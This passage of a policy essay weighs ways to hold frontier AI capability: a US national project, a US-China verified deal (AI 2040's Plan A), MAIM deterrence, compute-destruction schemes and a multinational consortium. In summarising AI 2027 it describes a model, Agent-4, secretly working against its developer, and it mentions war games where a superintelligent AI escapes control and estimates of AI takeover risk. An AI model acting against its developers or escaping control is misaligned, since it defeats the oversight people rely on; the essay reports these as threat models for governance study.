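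Another objection was that one project and several companies should be compared at the same level of capability. A project with more compute has more capable models at any given date, which makes them more worth stealing. At equal capability, the models are equally valuable and the single project is better defended. This is the right comparison for a hold at an agreed capability limit. The reply was that China's motivation would still be higher, because it would see a national project as a sign that the United States thought AGI decisive and meant to dominate.

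*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an investigation of security at the leading American laboratories, found severe weaknesses that the country would have to fix with or without a national project. According to the report, Chinese intelligence had already infiltrated the laboratories, and other countries' services probably had too. American data centres also depend on Chinese factories for important components, and someone could tamper with many of these before delivery. Merging the laboratories would not fix these problems, and it could give a spy at one company access to the secrets of all of them.

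Attacks have also become easier since then. If Z.ai's newest model is as good at building exploits as the House committees reported, attackers can try every weak point at every company. That is a reason to have fewer systems to defend, but defenders can use the same kind of model to find their weak points first.

### The verdict, and how easily one project could stop

Hadshar and Davidson think it is very unclear whether centralising frontier AI development would be good or bad, and that anyone very confident it would be good should reconsider. Their best guess is that it would be bad on balance, mainly because a single project would concentrate power. They do not expect large benefits to offset this, because China would probably race harder and try harder to steal the weights, and regulation could reduce much of the domestic racing without centralisation.

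They also say they would be wrong if China did not speed up as much as the United States, if only a single project could be secure enough, or if regulation did not work. They thought it "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of racing between Western companies, but two years later, in 2026, the US government still relies mostly on voluntary promises, which counts against their view.

Several critics thought the verdict depended on the essay's low estimate of the danger from misaligned AI, which was below 10%. One compared building each AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic. By the survival formula, if each draw carries a 5% risk, the total risk is 14% for three projects and 26% for six. Davidson answered that one good project might also save the rest by finding an alignment method that works or producing convincing evidence that ordinary training makes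 models seek power. In the later exchange, one of the two wrote that two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six.

The critics' most relevant point for a hold is that one project is easier to stop than many, since fewer people have to agree. Either Hadshar or Davidson accepted this. Another critic added that a project without domestic rivals could investigate a warning sign, such as a model that seems to be scheming, before going further. A company with competitors close behind would find that much harder. Even so, the people in charge of a single project might not want to stop.

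### How *AI 2027* spends the lead

*AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario forecast by the AI Futures Project, works through such a decision. By August 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute, and American companies together have 70%. China has 10% and has put almost all of it into one project, DeepCent, which is two months behind. As a contingency, the White House plans to use the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain the data centres of trailing companies, which would raise its share to 50%.

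In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and asks to shelve it. The evidence is circumstantial, and managers fear that a pause would give the lead to China, which is two months behind. In the slowdown ending, one of the story's two, the committee overseeing OpenBrain votes six to four to slow down, and researchers eventually shut Agent-4 off. Its replacement is easier to monitor but speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold.

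The lead shrinks quickly, and in November the president carries out the consolidation. The government shuts down the five largest trailing American programmes and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain. The programmes' leaders consent and get places in the new project. OpenBrain's share of compute rises from 20% to 50%, but no further, because the remaining American chips are too scattered or too important elsewhere.

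In *AI 2027*, China nevertheless draws level by December. But OpenBrain now has five times as much compute, and because AI systems do all the research on both sides, human ingenuity can no longer make up the difference. By February 2028 the American AI speeds up research by a factor of 200 and the Chinese AI by a factor of 150. American cyberattacks also slow China by about 25% in December and 40% by February, so pooling is not the only source of the new lead.

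OpenBrain uses up its lead on a slowdown, then consolidates to regain it. Its models return to their October level only in January, so the slowdown allows about three months of safety work. Once OpenBrain is ahead again, it does not freeze capability. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers war if it can't get one, but the president chooses to outrace China. In April the project builds a superintelligence while some researchers beg for more time. They are refused because DeepCent is close behind.

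The slowdown ending is a single scenario, and the AI Futures Project chose every number in it. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi describes it as closer to a last desperate gamble than a strategy, useful for showing that a good outcome is possible in theory. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project calls a similar approach "Burn the Lead" and ranks it as a fallback, and the group now recommends a joint slowdown with China. Even with such a deal and years of extra time, its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, Rodriguez and Cox report. A hold of a few months would presumably leave more risk.

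### Whether a project founded to win would stop

Why a project was founded is likely to influence what it does with its lead. The US-China Commission's 2024 proposal, as Hastings-Woodhouse quotes it, called for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Officials who had won money and emergency powers from Congress with that argument would find it hard to explain why they had stopped just short of the goal. Hadshar and Davidson similarly argue that centralising could lengthen the lead but make a pause less likely, because the story about beating China would be stronger. A critic objected that a government might centralise to make AI safe instead. The reply was that this seemed much less likely, given how common the rhetoric about beating China already was.

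The Manhattan Project suggests that a national project might not use its lead to hold. The Americans started it largely out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. In November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project carried on at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the following month because the original reason for the project had gone. He is the only scientist known to have resigned for that reason. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the United States was still at war with Japan, whereas a hold would take place in peacetime.

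The United States decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb in peacetime. In October 1949 the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission unanimously opposed a crash programme to build one, and some of them hoped that American restraint would set an example. But the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb two months earlier, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to continue after advisers told him that the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb too. The government had a monopoly on American nuclear weapons development and could have stopped, as its scientific advisers recommended, but it continued because of Soviet progress.

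American politics in 2026 gives little reason to expect a different decision. Klaassen and McDonald, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, describe how Western leaders have recast competition with China as a race for supremacy that only one side can win. When the heads of the four companies endorsed pacing in September, David Sacks and others answered that adversaries without such scruples would catch up, and Berkowitz noted that nobody in China was similarly changing their mind. In late 2024, one commenter on the essay had abandoned a draft on the same subject after concluding that Trump would put someone in charge who neither understood nor cared about the dangers.

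When the same administration became concerned about finished models, it restricted Anthropic's and delayed OpenAI's, but neither step made the next model less capable. A government that owned the project could keep its best models secret and continue training, which would address its security concerns without holding capability.

Pooling compute makes it safer to stop, but the longer lead also makes victory look closer. With a two-month lead, the argument against stopping is that China would win, but with a one-year lead it may be that the United States could win outright. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the president decides to race just after the project has pulled ahead again.

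Stopping for a while could make a later race faster. Forethought's essay *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this concern about the AI Futures Project's proposed deal with China, under which compute would keep growing while software stands still. Total compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 under that plan, or nearly fivefold a year. If the deal broke down, AI systems could use all the new chips at once to improve themselves. A one-sided hold of a year would build up much less compute, but no rival would have promised to hold too. The project would restart with several times the compute it had when it stopped, and with a rival a few months behind or less.

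## A two-party deal between the United States and China

A country that holds alone has to start scaling again when its rival catches up, so it would do better to get the rival to stop as well. In a two-party deal, Washington and Beijing would hold each other responsible for their developers and inspect each other's data centres. If a laboratory in Hangzhou trained past the limit, Washington would complain to Beijing, whether or not Beijing had known about the run.

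A government might be able to answer for its developers through a regulator with real power over several companies, though supporters of consolidation tend to assume that it must merge them into a national project. The most detailed plan for a deal between the United States and China relies on regulators and aims to increase the number of developers.

### What two parties gain and lose

Two parties can reach agreement more easily than many can. If each party had a 70% chance of accepting a proposed limit, two would both accept it 49% of the time, while five would all accept it only 17% of the time. Inspection is also simpler. If every party inspects every other, two parties need two inspection teams, five need 20 and twelve need 132.

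Retaliation also works better between two parties than among several. The obvious response to a breach is to start scaling again, but in a five-party deal that ends the hold for the three parties that neither cheated nor retaliated. Sanctions would spare those three, but each party would rather let another bear the cost of imposing them. In a two-party deal, the injured side knows that nobody else will act if it doesn't.

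However, a two-party deal has no neutral party to settle disputes. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. Complaints under the treaty went to a commission of Americans and Soviets, with no third party to rule between them, and the Soviet government did not admit the breach until 1989. The treaty survived the dispute because the unfinished radar changed little in the meantime, but a hidden training run could matter within months.

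A two-party deal also ends when either side leaves. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles ended when the United States withdrew in 2019. A wider treaty can survive an exit. When North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, nearly 190 other states stayed in. But extra members don't help if the one that leaves is indispensable. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had seven member countries and fell apart after the United States left in 2018. The United States and China are both indispensable to a deal on frontier AI, so a wider treaty would probably not survive the exit of either.

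### A deal that keeps the companies separate

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the group's position as a belief that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

In the scenario, as Hamamoto (2026) describes it in *What Is AI 2040?*, the American president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Owners of large data centres declare what they hold, each country inspects the other's sites, and everybody stops training new models while existing ones keep running. Training resumes in 2030, and for five years companies build stronger models under an agreed ceiling. In 2035 the best models match top human experts in every field, and the governments stop raising the ceiling until 2040.

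The scenario therefore contains two capability holds, one of up to a year and one of about five years, and neither involves merging companies. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, explains that each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, describes a ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and rate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others would go on training models for profit, but only in data centres that both countries monitor, which Alexander thinks could contain at least 98.5% of existing chips.

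Companies would also have to publish their research, including how they train each model. Customers' conversations and model weights would stay private. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal and policy publication, that publishing the research would let outside scientists judge whether a training run is safe, rather than only a few officials whom a company might capture. People would also notice if a regulator punished one company and spared another for the same conduct. Outside scientists would provide some of the neutral scrutiny that a two-party deal lacks, and Kokotajlo would add inspectors from countries such as Singapore and Switzerland.

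The proposal deliberately spreads development across countries because it ranks concentration of power second among the dangers of superintelligence, after loss of control. Having several companies in one country is not enough, because the government could nationalize them all at once. Kokotajlo called that "a monopoly waiting to happen". If companies in many countries reach the frontier, other states have less reason to fear that one power will dominate them, and so less reason to go to war over AI. Spreading development takes little extra effort, because published research and slower progress let followers catch up.

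More developers should make the hold more fragile. Under the survival formula, a five-year hold has a 74% chance of lasting if there are two developers and each has a 3% yearly chance of defecting. With thirty developers, each one's yearly chance would have to be about 0.2%. The proposal relies on inspection and publication to bring the chance down that far. Publication should help, because a secret advantage is much of what a defector gains, but no government has run a comparable system.

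Separate companies might also make it harder for a government to cheat. A government could order a single closed project to break the limit without anyone outside knowing. Four companies would each have their own staff and investors, and a reason to expose a rival that gets special treatment.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the arrangement politically impossible. The reader argued that a government that considered superintelligence dangerous enough to justify a deal with China would never leave it in private hands, and that an electorate that dislikes AI companies would welcome a takeover. The reader may be right about what would happen, but that doesn't mean the deal requires a takeover. Making a takeover a condition would also delay the deal, because there are legal obstacles to seizing healthy American companies.

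### The authors' odds, and Plans B, C, D and S

*AI 2040* sets Plan A beside four alternatives, one of which comes in two versions. The letters roughly follow those that Greenblatt, one of the six authors, used in 2025. Hamamoto collected the authors' estimates from a supplement to the scenario:

| Plan | What the United States does | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance the plan happens |
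|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Regulates its own companies, without sabotage | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves it to the top laboratory to spend some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
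| S | Seeks a worldwide halt to frontier development | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated the time and takeover risk for each plan, assuming the United States attempts it from early 2029. Lifland is confident that Plan A is better than Plans B to D, but not in the exact figures. The chances in the last column come from five authors, who all think Plan D is the most likely. The 80,000 Hours summary puts the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5–20%.

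The authors disagree widely about the chance of an AI takeover. Under Plan C, Greenblatt puts it at about 20%, while Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, the lead author, put it at about 70%. A government that shared Greenblatt's view would have much less reason to accept an intrusive deal.

Only Plan B merges the American laboratories. The president controls the merged project and refuses to admit foreign inspectors, so other countries can't check what the project is doing. Cyberattacks between the United States and China escalate to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to AI systems and moving closer to war. The authors consider even a well-run Plan B significantly worse than Plan A. Consolidation and the failure to make a deal occur together in this scenario, but the scenario isn't evidence that they must.

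Plan S is the closest to a long capability hold. Existing models keep running, and people can use them about twice as much because no chips go to training. Research on better algorithms becomes illegal, and progress slows at least tenfold. The paper is sympathetic to the plan but expects such a halt to collapse within a decade or so. The race would then restart after less safety progress, because researchers would have had only weaker systems to study.

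The choice between Plans A and S depends on how long a deal can last and on whether stronger systems help with safety early on. *Executive summary*, in passages quoted by hardlyworking1, favors versions of Plan S in which the world stops for several years, makes a plan and then resumes. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by thezvi, doubts that Plan A would work but thinks trying it might produce the evidence to convince leaders to switch to Plan S.

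### Dry tinder and the threat to destroy compute

Chips would pile up under Plan A and speed up any race that followed a breakdown. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls them dry tinder. He cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the compute makes AI improve itself about five times as fast, while Kokotajlo put the figure at about three times in the Lawfare interview. In the scenario, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and 10,000-fold by 2040. If AI systems would have needed a year to reach superintelligence with the compute of 2030, by 2033 they would need about two weeks on the higher estimate and six weeks on the lower one. By 2040 they would need about 14 hours or four and a half days. Even a one-year hold in which compute grew fivefold would make a later race two to three times as fast.

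Unused software would also pile up, because companies would publish dangerous algorithms that the governments had forbidden them to use. A defector could adopt all of them at once, and as AI spread, more developers would have enough chips to try this each year.

Plan A includes a scheme called "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each country's chips would be within easy reach of its rival. The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other side. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own data centres rather than let its rival seize them, leaving both with roughly the compute they had before the deal. Kokotajlo described the scheme as a fail-safe and said Plan A would still be possible without it, but riskier.

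Davidson doubts that it would work quickly enough. If a breach takes days to detect, the defector may already have superintelligence or may have copied its weights elsewhere. The defector could also send troops to defend its data centres. A third power at the frontier would make enforcement harder. If Europe had to place some of its data centres within reach of the United States and some within reach of China, neither country could stop Europe on its own.

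His most serious doubt is whether the injured side would want to carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because countries fear retaliation if they attack. Here the same fear would discourage the punishment, since a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own. Suppose the United States defects in 2040, when the scenario gives it 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. After the destruction, each would fall back on older chips in storage, of which the United States has 80% and China 8%. China's compute would drop from about half of America's to a tenth, and China would still be behind on whatever the Americans had secretly built. The threat also has to cover chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the economy.

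Kokotajlo argues that every year of the deal gives both countries more to lose from a breakdown. That should discourage defection, but it also makes the threat of destruction less believable. Larsen accepts that building so many data centres is wise only if rapid scaling brings large benefits and both verification and destruction are reliable. Davidson would rather freeze the chip supply and let software improve slowly. He argues that the world could switch to more chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips it had already built. However, better software leaks more easily to covert projects, and some of it would produce models whose reasoning people can't read.

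Countries that wanted only a capability hold could freeze both the chip supply and software. They would have less compute for safety research, but also far less compute to drive rapid capability gains if the hold failed.

### Deterrence without a deal

Rivals might restrain each other without an agreement. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that aggressively pursues dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage could range from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think the great powers already deter each other this way, because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

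MAIM and compute destruction both threaten hardware, but under Plan A, two governments agree on a limit, admit inspectors and deliberately make their new data centres vulnerable. MAIM requires none of this, so it could restrain a government that refuses to negotiate. It would produce a hold only if each side stopped before the point where it expected an attack.

Neither side can be sure where that point is. A data centre that serves customers looks much like one that trains a stronger model. Attacking too early could start a needless war, while waiting too long would mean attacking a country that already has the decisive system. Lifland estimates that the whole dangerous period under Plan D lasts about a year, which leaves little time to gather proof. Fear of sabotage also encourages states to hide and scatter their projects, which makes a verified deal harder to reach later.

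Consolidation doesn't help here either. A single national project is a clear target, and rivals could easily see it as the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to punish. Several companies with foreign customers look less threatening, although a determined attacker would have more sites to hit.

### What Washington and Beijing would have to accept

Merging companies would not resolve the disagreement between the two governments. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, both of which Washington would probably refuse. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Some commentators quoted by thezvi similarly think China might accept equality with the United States but not a treaty that makes American superiority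 permanent.

Kokotajlo doesn't expect China to want a deal yet. He told 80,000 Hours that its leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and think time is on their side. They might change their minds if they saw more incidents like the Hugging Face breach, or if they concluded that the American advantage in compute would keep them behind. He guessed that the United States was less likely than China to want a deal, because the country in the lead has more reason to carry on.

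*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay critical of the AI Futures Project's plan, points out that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries, so it may never feel that it is losing. The essay mainly objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for models to learn on the job. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until both agree to a ban. The critic thinks no government would make its economy so vulnerable to a rival without knowing how the two would resolve such disputes. One side might also use the power to destroy compute for an unrelated purpose.

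The critic adds that nuclear deterrence benefits from radar that can detect a launch, whereas the alarm over AI might come from a panel of experts who disagree. Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better procedure, and that even an unstructured deal would be better than the present race. The objection is weaker against a plain hold, because two governments that freeze capability at one level have to agree on a definition only once, while they would have to reopen the argument over a moving ceiling whenever someone wanted to raise it.

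Citizens would also have to accept nearly all AI use running through monitored data centres, and the critic thinks the promises not to store people's conversations are weak. Kokotajlo answered that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, and that Plan A would still work if much more AI use were private.

### Third countries and open-weight models

Alexander and Kokotajlo differ on how much other countries matter. Alexander describes them as observers with little real voting power, included as a gesture because no other country can do much with AI. Kokotajlo thinks the deal can start with two parties but can't stay that way, since important parts of the chip supply chain are in other countries and more countries will build advanced AI. In the scenario, most of the world joins within the first year.

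For a hold of a year or two, Alexander is probably right. A developer that is several years behind can't break it, and two governments can pressure the few countries that make advanced chips. In a ten-year hold, some of those developers would reach the limit, and the deal would lose the simplicity of having only two parties.

Open-weight models shorten that time. Once a company publishes a model's weights, two governments can stop it from publishing the next one but can't recall the copies. When a hold begins, a developer in a third country could already have the best open model, which may be only months behind the frontier, and use it for research. Plan A recommends against publishing frontier weights because a covert project could use them to automate its own research. In the paper's default scenario, AI needs only two months to get from the level of top experts to superintelligence. Anyone,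 including terrorists who want help with biological weapons, can also strip the safeguards from an open model.

In his reply to the critic, however, Kokotajlo said that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban. The ban would still be hard to negotiate, because it would fall more heavily on China, whose companies have made open weights central to how they compete. If a hold began before such a ban, the hold's limit would have to account for the models anyone could already download.

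### Whether each government can answer for its laboratories

Beijing has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow rules that deal largely with political content. In 2025, regulators pressed large technology companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips that the companies wanted. An order to stop training above a limit would be consistent with these interventions.

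But being able to stop a company is different from running its research. Chinese laboratories compete with each other for staff, chips and customers, and many of them are private. As far as outsiders know, the state has not capped their models' capabilities or pooled their compute. A Chinese regulator would need to understand what dozens of laboratories were doing before Beijing could promise anything about them.

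China would also need to find its chips. Kokotajlo pointed out that smuggling may leave even the Chinese government unsure where some of them are. A deal that both governments wanted could still fail because Beijing couldn't account for the missing hardware and Washington suspected a covert project. He said that, for a deal, China knowing where the chips are matters more than the United States knowing. He would either enforce export controls properly or repeal them. Merging the known Chinese laboratories into a national project would not locate smuggled chips.

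The United States has the opposite difficulty. Its companies' largest data centres are easy to find, but a president who signed a hold could not enforce it at home unless Congress acted.

### The talks so far

The two governments have had little official discussion of limits on AI. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement on the risks of frontier AI, at a summit in Britain in November 2023. Their officials held a first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most specific commitment the two countries have made on AI, and it does not limit the training of models.

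As of early December 2026, no agreement between the two governments limits frontier training or lets either inspect the other's data centres. American policy has mostly moved away from such a deal. Treasury Secretary Bessent has ruled out a pause, saying China wouldn't join, and the November rule on overseas data centres tightened the chip controls. Kokotajlo thinks such controls have probably made cooperation less likely, mainly because of chip smuggling.

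He also thinks governments can change course quickly. The Trump administration went from opposing all AI regulation to blocking Anthropic's models in June. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games, and in a fair number of them the United States and China agreed to shut down their data centres, usually after a superintelligent AI had escaped control. Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he wants with the Second World War, when American and Soviet staffs were in constant contact while their governments kept spying on each other.

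Since publishing Plan A, Kokotajlo and his coauthors have changed their minds about the order of events. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he regretted that nothing important happens in the scenario until China signs, because China is more likely to join a system that already works in the United States. In August the group suggested several domestic rules, which Hamamoto lists. One is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally, which would amount to a short capability hold. Another would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

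On 30 September Kokotajlo proposed a milder measure to a Senate subcommittee. He cited estimates that leading laboratories use around half of their compute for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to about 10%. Congress could apply such a rule to each company separately, but capability could still rise because their stocks of chips are growing fast.

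## A multinational consortium as the only frontier developer

A multinational consortium would allow only one frontier project, owned by its members, whereas a deal between the United States and China can leave every AI company in place. Anyone who wanted to break a capability hold under a consortium would have to hide a training run from all the members or persuade them to break their own limit.

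*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposed the strictest version, a secure facility that would be the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully train advanced AI. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, sketched a civilian project that would grow from a few companies and countries. He calls it a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues used the same name for a European project in *CERN for AI* (2024), and their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, published a plan for its institutions a year later in *Building CERN for AI*. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global satellite network.

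### Members, money and votes

The choice of founding members determines which developers the project can absorb. All twelve leading developers are American or Chinese companies. The Centre for Future Generations would start with the EU and its close neighbours, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada, so its project would absorb none of the twelve. Brundage wants the United States to lead from the beginning, together with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and countries important to the chip industry.

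Forethought names nine founders: the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance to the chip supply, to make China more likely to join later. Eight of the nine have no leading developer, but some of them have leverage over chips. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that the most advanced chip factories need. Forethought suggests that these countries could offer the United States money, talent and a secure chip supply, and threaten to withhold equipment if it went ahead alone. Unless China joined, the consortium would face the same five Chinese developers as an American national project.

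The proposals differ greatly in cost. Juijn and colleagues estimated €31.5 billion over three years. Of that, about €13 billion would buy 200,000 Nvidia "superchips", each containing two AI chips, €11.5 billion would pay for networking and buildings, and €4.5 billion would pay 3,000 staff. The total is large for public spending but well below the $80 billion that Microsoft alone planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025.

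Forethought proposes that members invest in proportion to their shares and hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to do the work. The consortium would pay for training runs three or even ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The American share of one such run would be $520 billion. Spending on this scale would also bring the capability limit closer, which Forethought accepts in exchange for a bigger lead and more freedom to stop.

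Brundage would pool resources in a different order, with members first building secure chips and data centres together, then sharing safety research, and only later combining their work on capabilities. If they combined that work before the infrastructure was secure, thieves could steal everything the project had learned. One company might commit 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its commitment to 3%. Members could also sign commitments that take effect only once enough others have signed. No member takes a big risk this way, but the project might not lead the field for years.

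Countries that give up the right to compete expect something in return. Hausenloy and colleagues propose sharing scientific breakthroughs, such as new medicines, equally among all signatories, but letting only vetted researchers work on the most advanced systems. Brundage would give the whole world access to weaker versions of the best model. The Centre for Future Generations would let full members into the consortium's most sensitive work and restrict partial members to the rest.

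Under Forethought's proposal, countries that stay out but obey the training limit would also get restricted access to the models, a share of the profits, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that break the limit would lose all AI-related trade. The benefits are worth most to countries with no frontier developers, which give up the least by complying. The United States and China would have advanced AI anyway, and during a hold the consortium could not offer them stronger AI.

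Forethought's proposal is the most specific about voting. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other eight founders would together hold 15%, and countries in good standing would hold 10%. Governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes. A simple majority would decide most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

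The United States and the other founders together would have 67% of the shares, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision. But if companies bought the whole 23% and only governments' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could reach two-thirds by itself. Its partners could then stop it only through the founders' vote, in which any four of the nine could block a decision.

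Votes don't prevent a government from seizing data centres on its own soil. Forethought would therefore put half of the compute outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, so that nobody could use them without the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These safeguards could help enforce a hold, but a single founder could also threaten to use its kill switch in an unrelated dispute.

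The other designs leave more undecided. In the Centre for Future Generations' plan, member governments would control the board and companies could only advise. Strategic decisions might need a supermajority of all members and a supermajority of the founders. Brundage warns that a member with a secret AI project could vote to slow down the joint one and use the time to catch up. A vote for a hold is therefore weak evidence that a government intends to comply with it.

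### Why the ban matters more than the pooling

If governments pooled their money, chips and researchers but left everyone else free to train frontier models, their project would have to keep scaling or lose its lead, and researchers who disliked a freeze could leave and start a competitor. Brundage accepts that the number and skill of outside developers would limit how long the project could slow down. In *Taking control* (2023), a set of policies against extinction risk that includes MAGIC, a worldwide cap on compute is what would allow the consortium to study dangerous systems without joining a race.

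If twelve separate developers each have a 5% yearly chance of defecting from the first day, the survival formula gives a three-year hold a 16% chance of lasting.

| Design | Rule on outside projects | Developers able to defect | Chance that a three-year hold lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | None | 13 | 14% |
| Brundage, if the seven American companies join | Left open | 6 | 40% |
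| Forethought, without China | Members ban them; other violators lose AI trade | 6 | 40% |
| Forethought, with China | The same | 1 | 86% |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Worldwide ban | 1 | 86% |

Only the proposals from Hausenloy and colleagues and from Forethought would make the consortium the only frontier developer. The European project would add a thirteenth developer if it succeeded. Brundage thinks competing with the joint project might or might not become illegal, depending on how far the coalition had got, so his 40% figure would hold only until new laboratories formed. The 86% figures depend on the assumptions that everyone outside the consortium obeys the ban and that the consortium is no more reckless than a company.

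Combining all twelve developers into one project would work much less well without a ban. If four new laboratories formed at the start of each year and each needed a year to reach the limit, the chance of holding for three years would fall from 86% to 46%. A ban would work nearly as well without the consortium. If inspection cut each company's yearly chance of defection from 5% to 0.5%, twelve separate companies would have an 83% chance of holding for three years. These rates are guesses, but with them, a government that could enforce the ban might not need the consortium.

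A consortium still adds to a ban by giving researchers a place to study the strongest systems without pressure to sell them, and by letting development resume later without a race. Hausenloy and colleagues would even make something like a hold the default. Their facility would first build provably safe models that match existing ones, then expand capability slowly. If it couldn't prove safety, it would stop and wait for new evidence. They would also bar its scientists from working on similar projects after leaving, which would make it harder for staff to found new laboratories.

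Hausenloy and colleagues suggested enforcing the ban by prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ operations outside the consortium. Cloud companies, which already track how much compute their customers use, would refuse larger jobs, and the signatories would check each other's enforcement. Members would also trace advanced chips and restrict their export to countries that broke the rules. The threshold was already low in 2023, since Juijn and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's training took about 10²⁵ operations.

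Forethought's threshold is 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher. A member could exceed it with the consortium's permission if inspectors verified that the new model would not be able to automate AI research to any meaningful degree. This is much closer to holding capability near the level of automated AI research, because it restricts the dangerous capability and leaves room for other large models. Both thresholds would have to fall as better algorithms achieved more with the same compute, and both proposals, Forethought's and that of Hausenloy and colleagues, allow for this.

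European governments are adding a developer. The French presidency announced a joint research laboratory on 2 December in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Seven countries are taking part, and the project combines public computing time with €800 million of private money over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and describes the aim as less dependence on American and Chinese suppliers. This initial funding is about a thirtieth of what Juijn and colleagues thought necessary, so the laboratory is unlikely to break a hold soon.

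Governments have shown more interest in inspecting frontier developers than in owning one together. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported in September that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. Such a body could help enforce a ban, but the leaders called for testing, which allows training to continue.

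### Intelsat and the end of its monopoly

Intelsat is the best evidence that a leading country will share a valuable technology it could have developed alone. In the early 1960s the United States was well ahead in communications satellites, and its allies had no rockets that could launch them. Yet it signed interim agreements in August 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that Washington wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and could not win the goodwill of poorer countries by imposing a system on them.

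Votes depended on expected use, estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1%, and the agreements guaranteed that new members could never push it below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the American votes, so at least some Europeans had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock, the extra requirement for budgets, contracts and launches fell to 8.5%, equal to the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The United States could then pass these decisions without European votes, but it still needed allies. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

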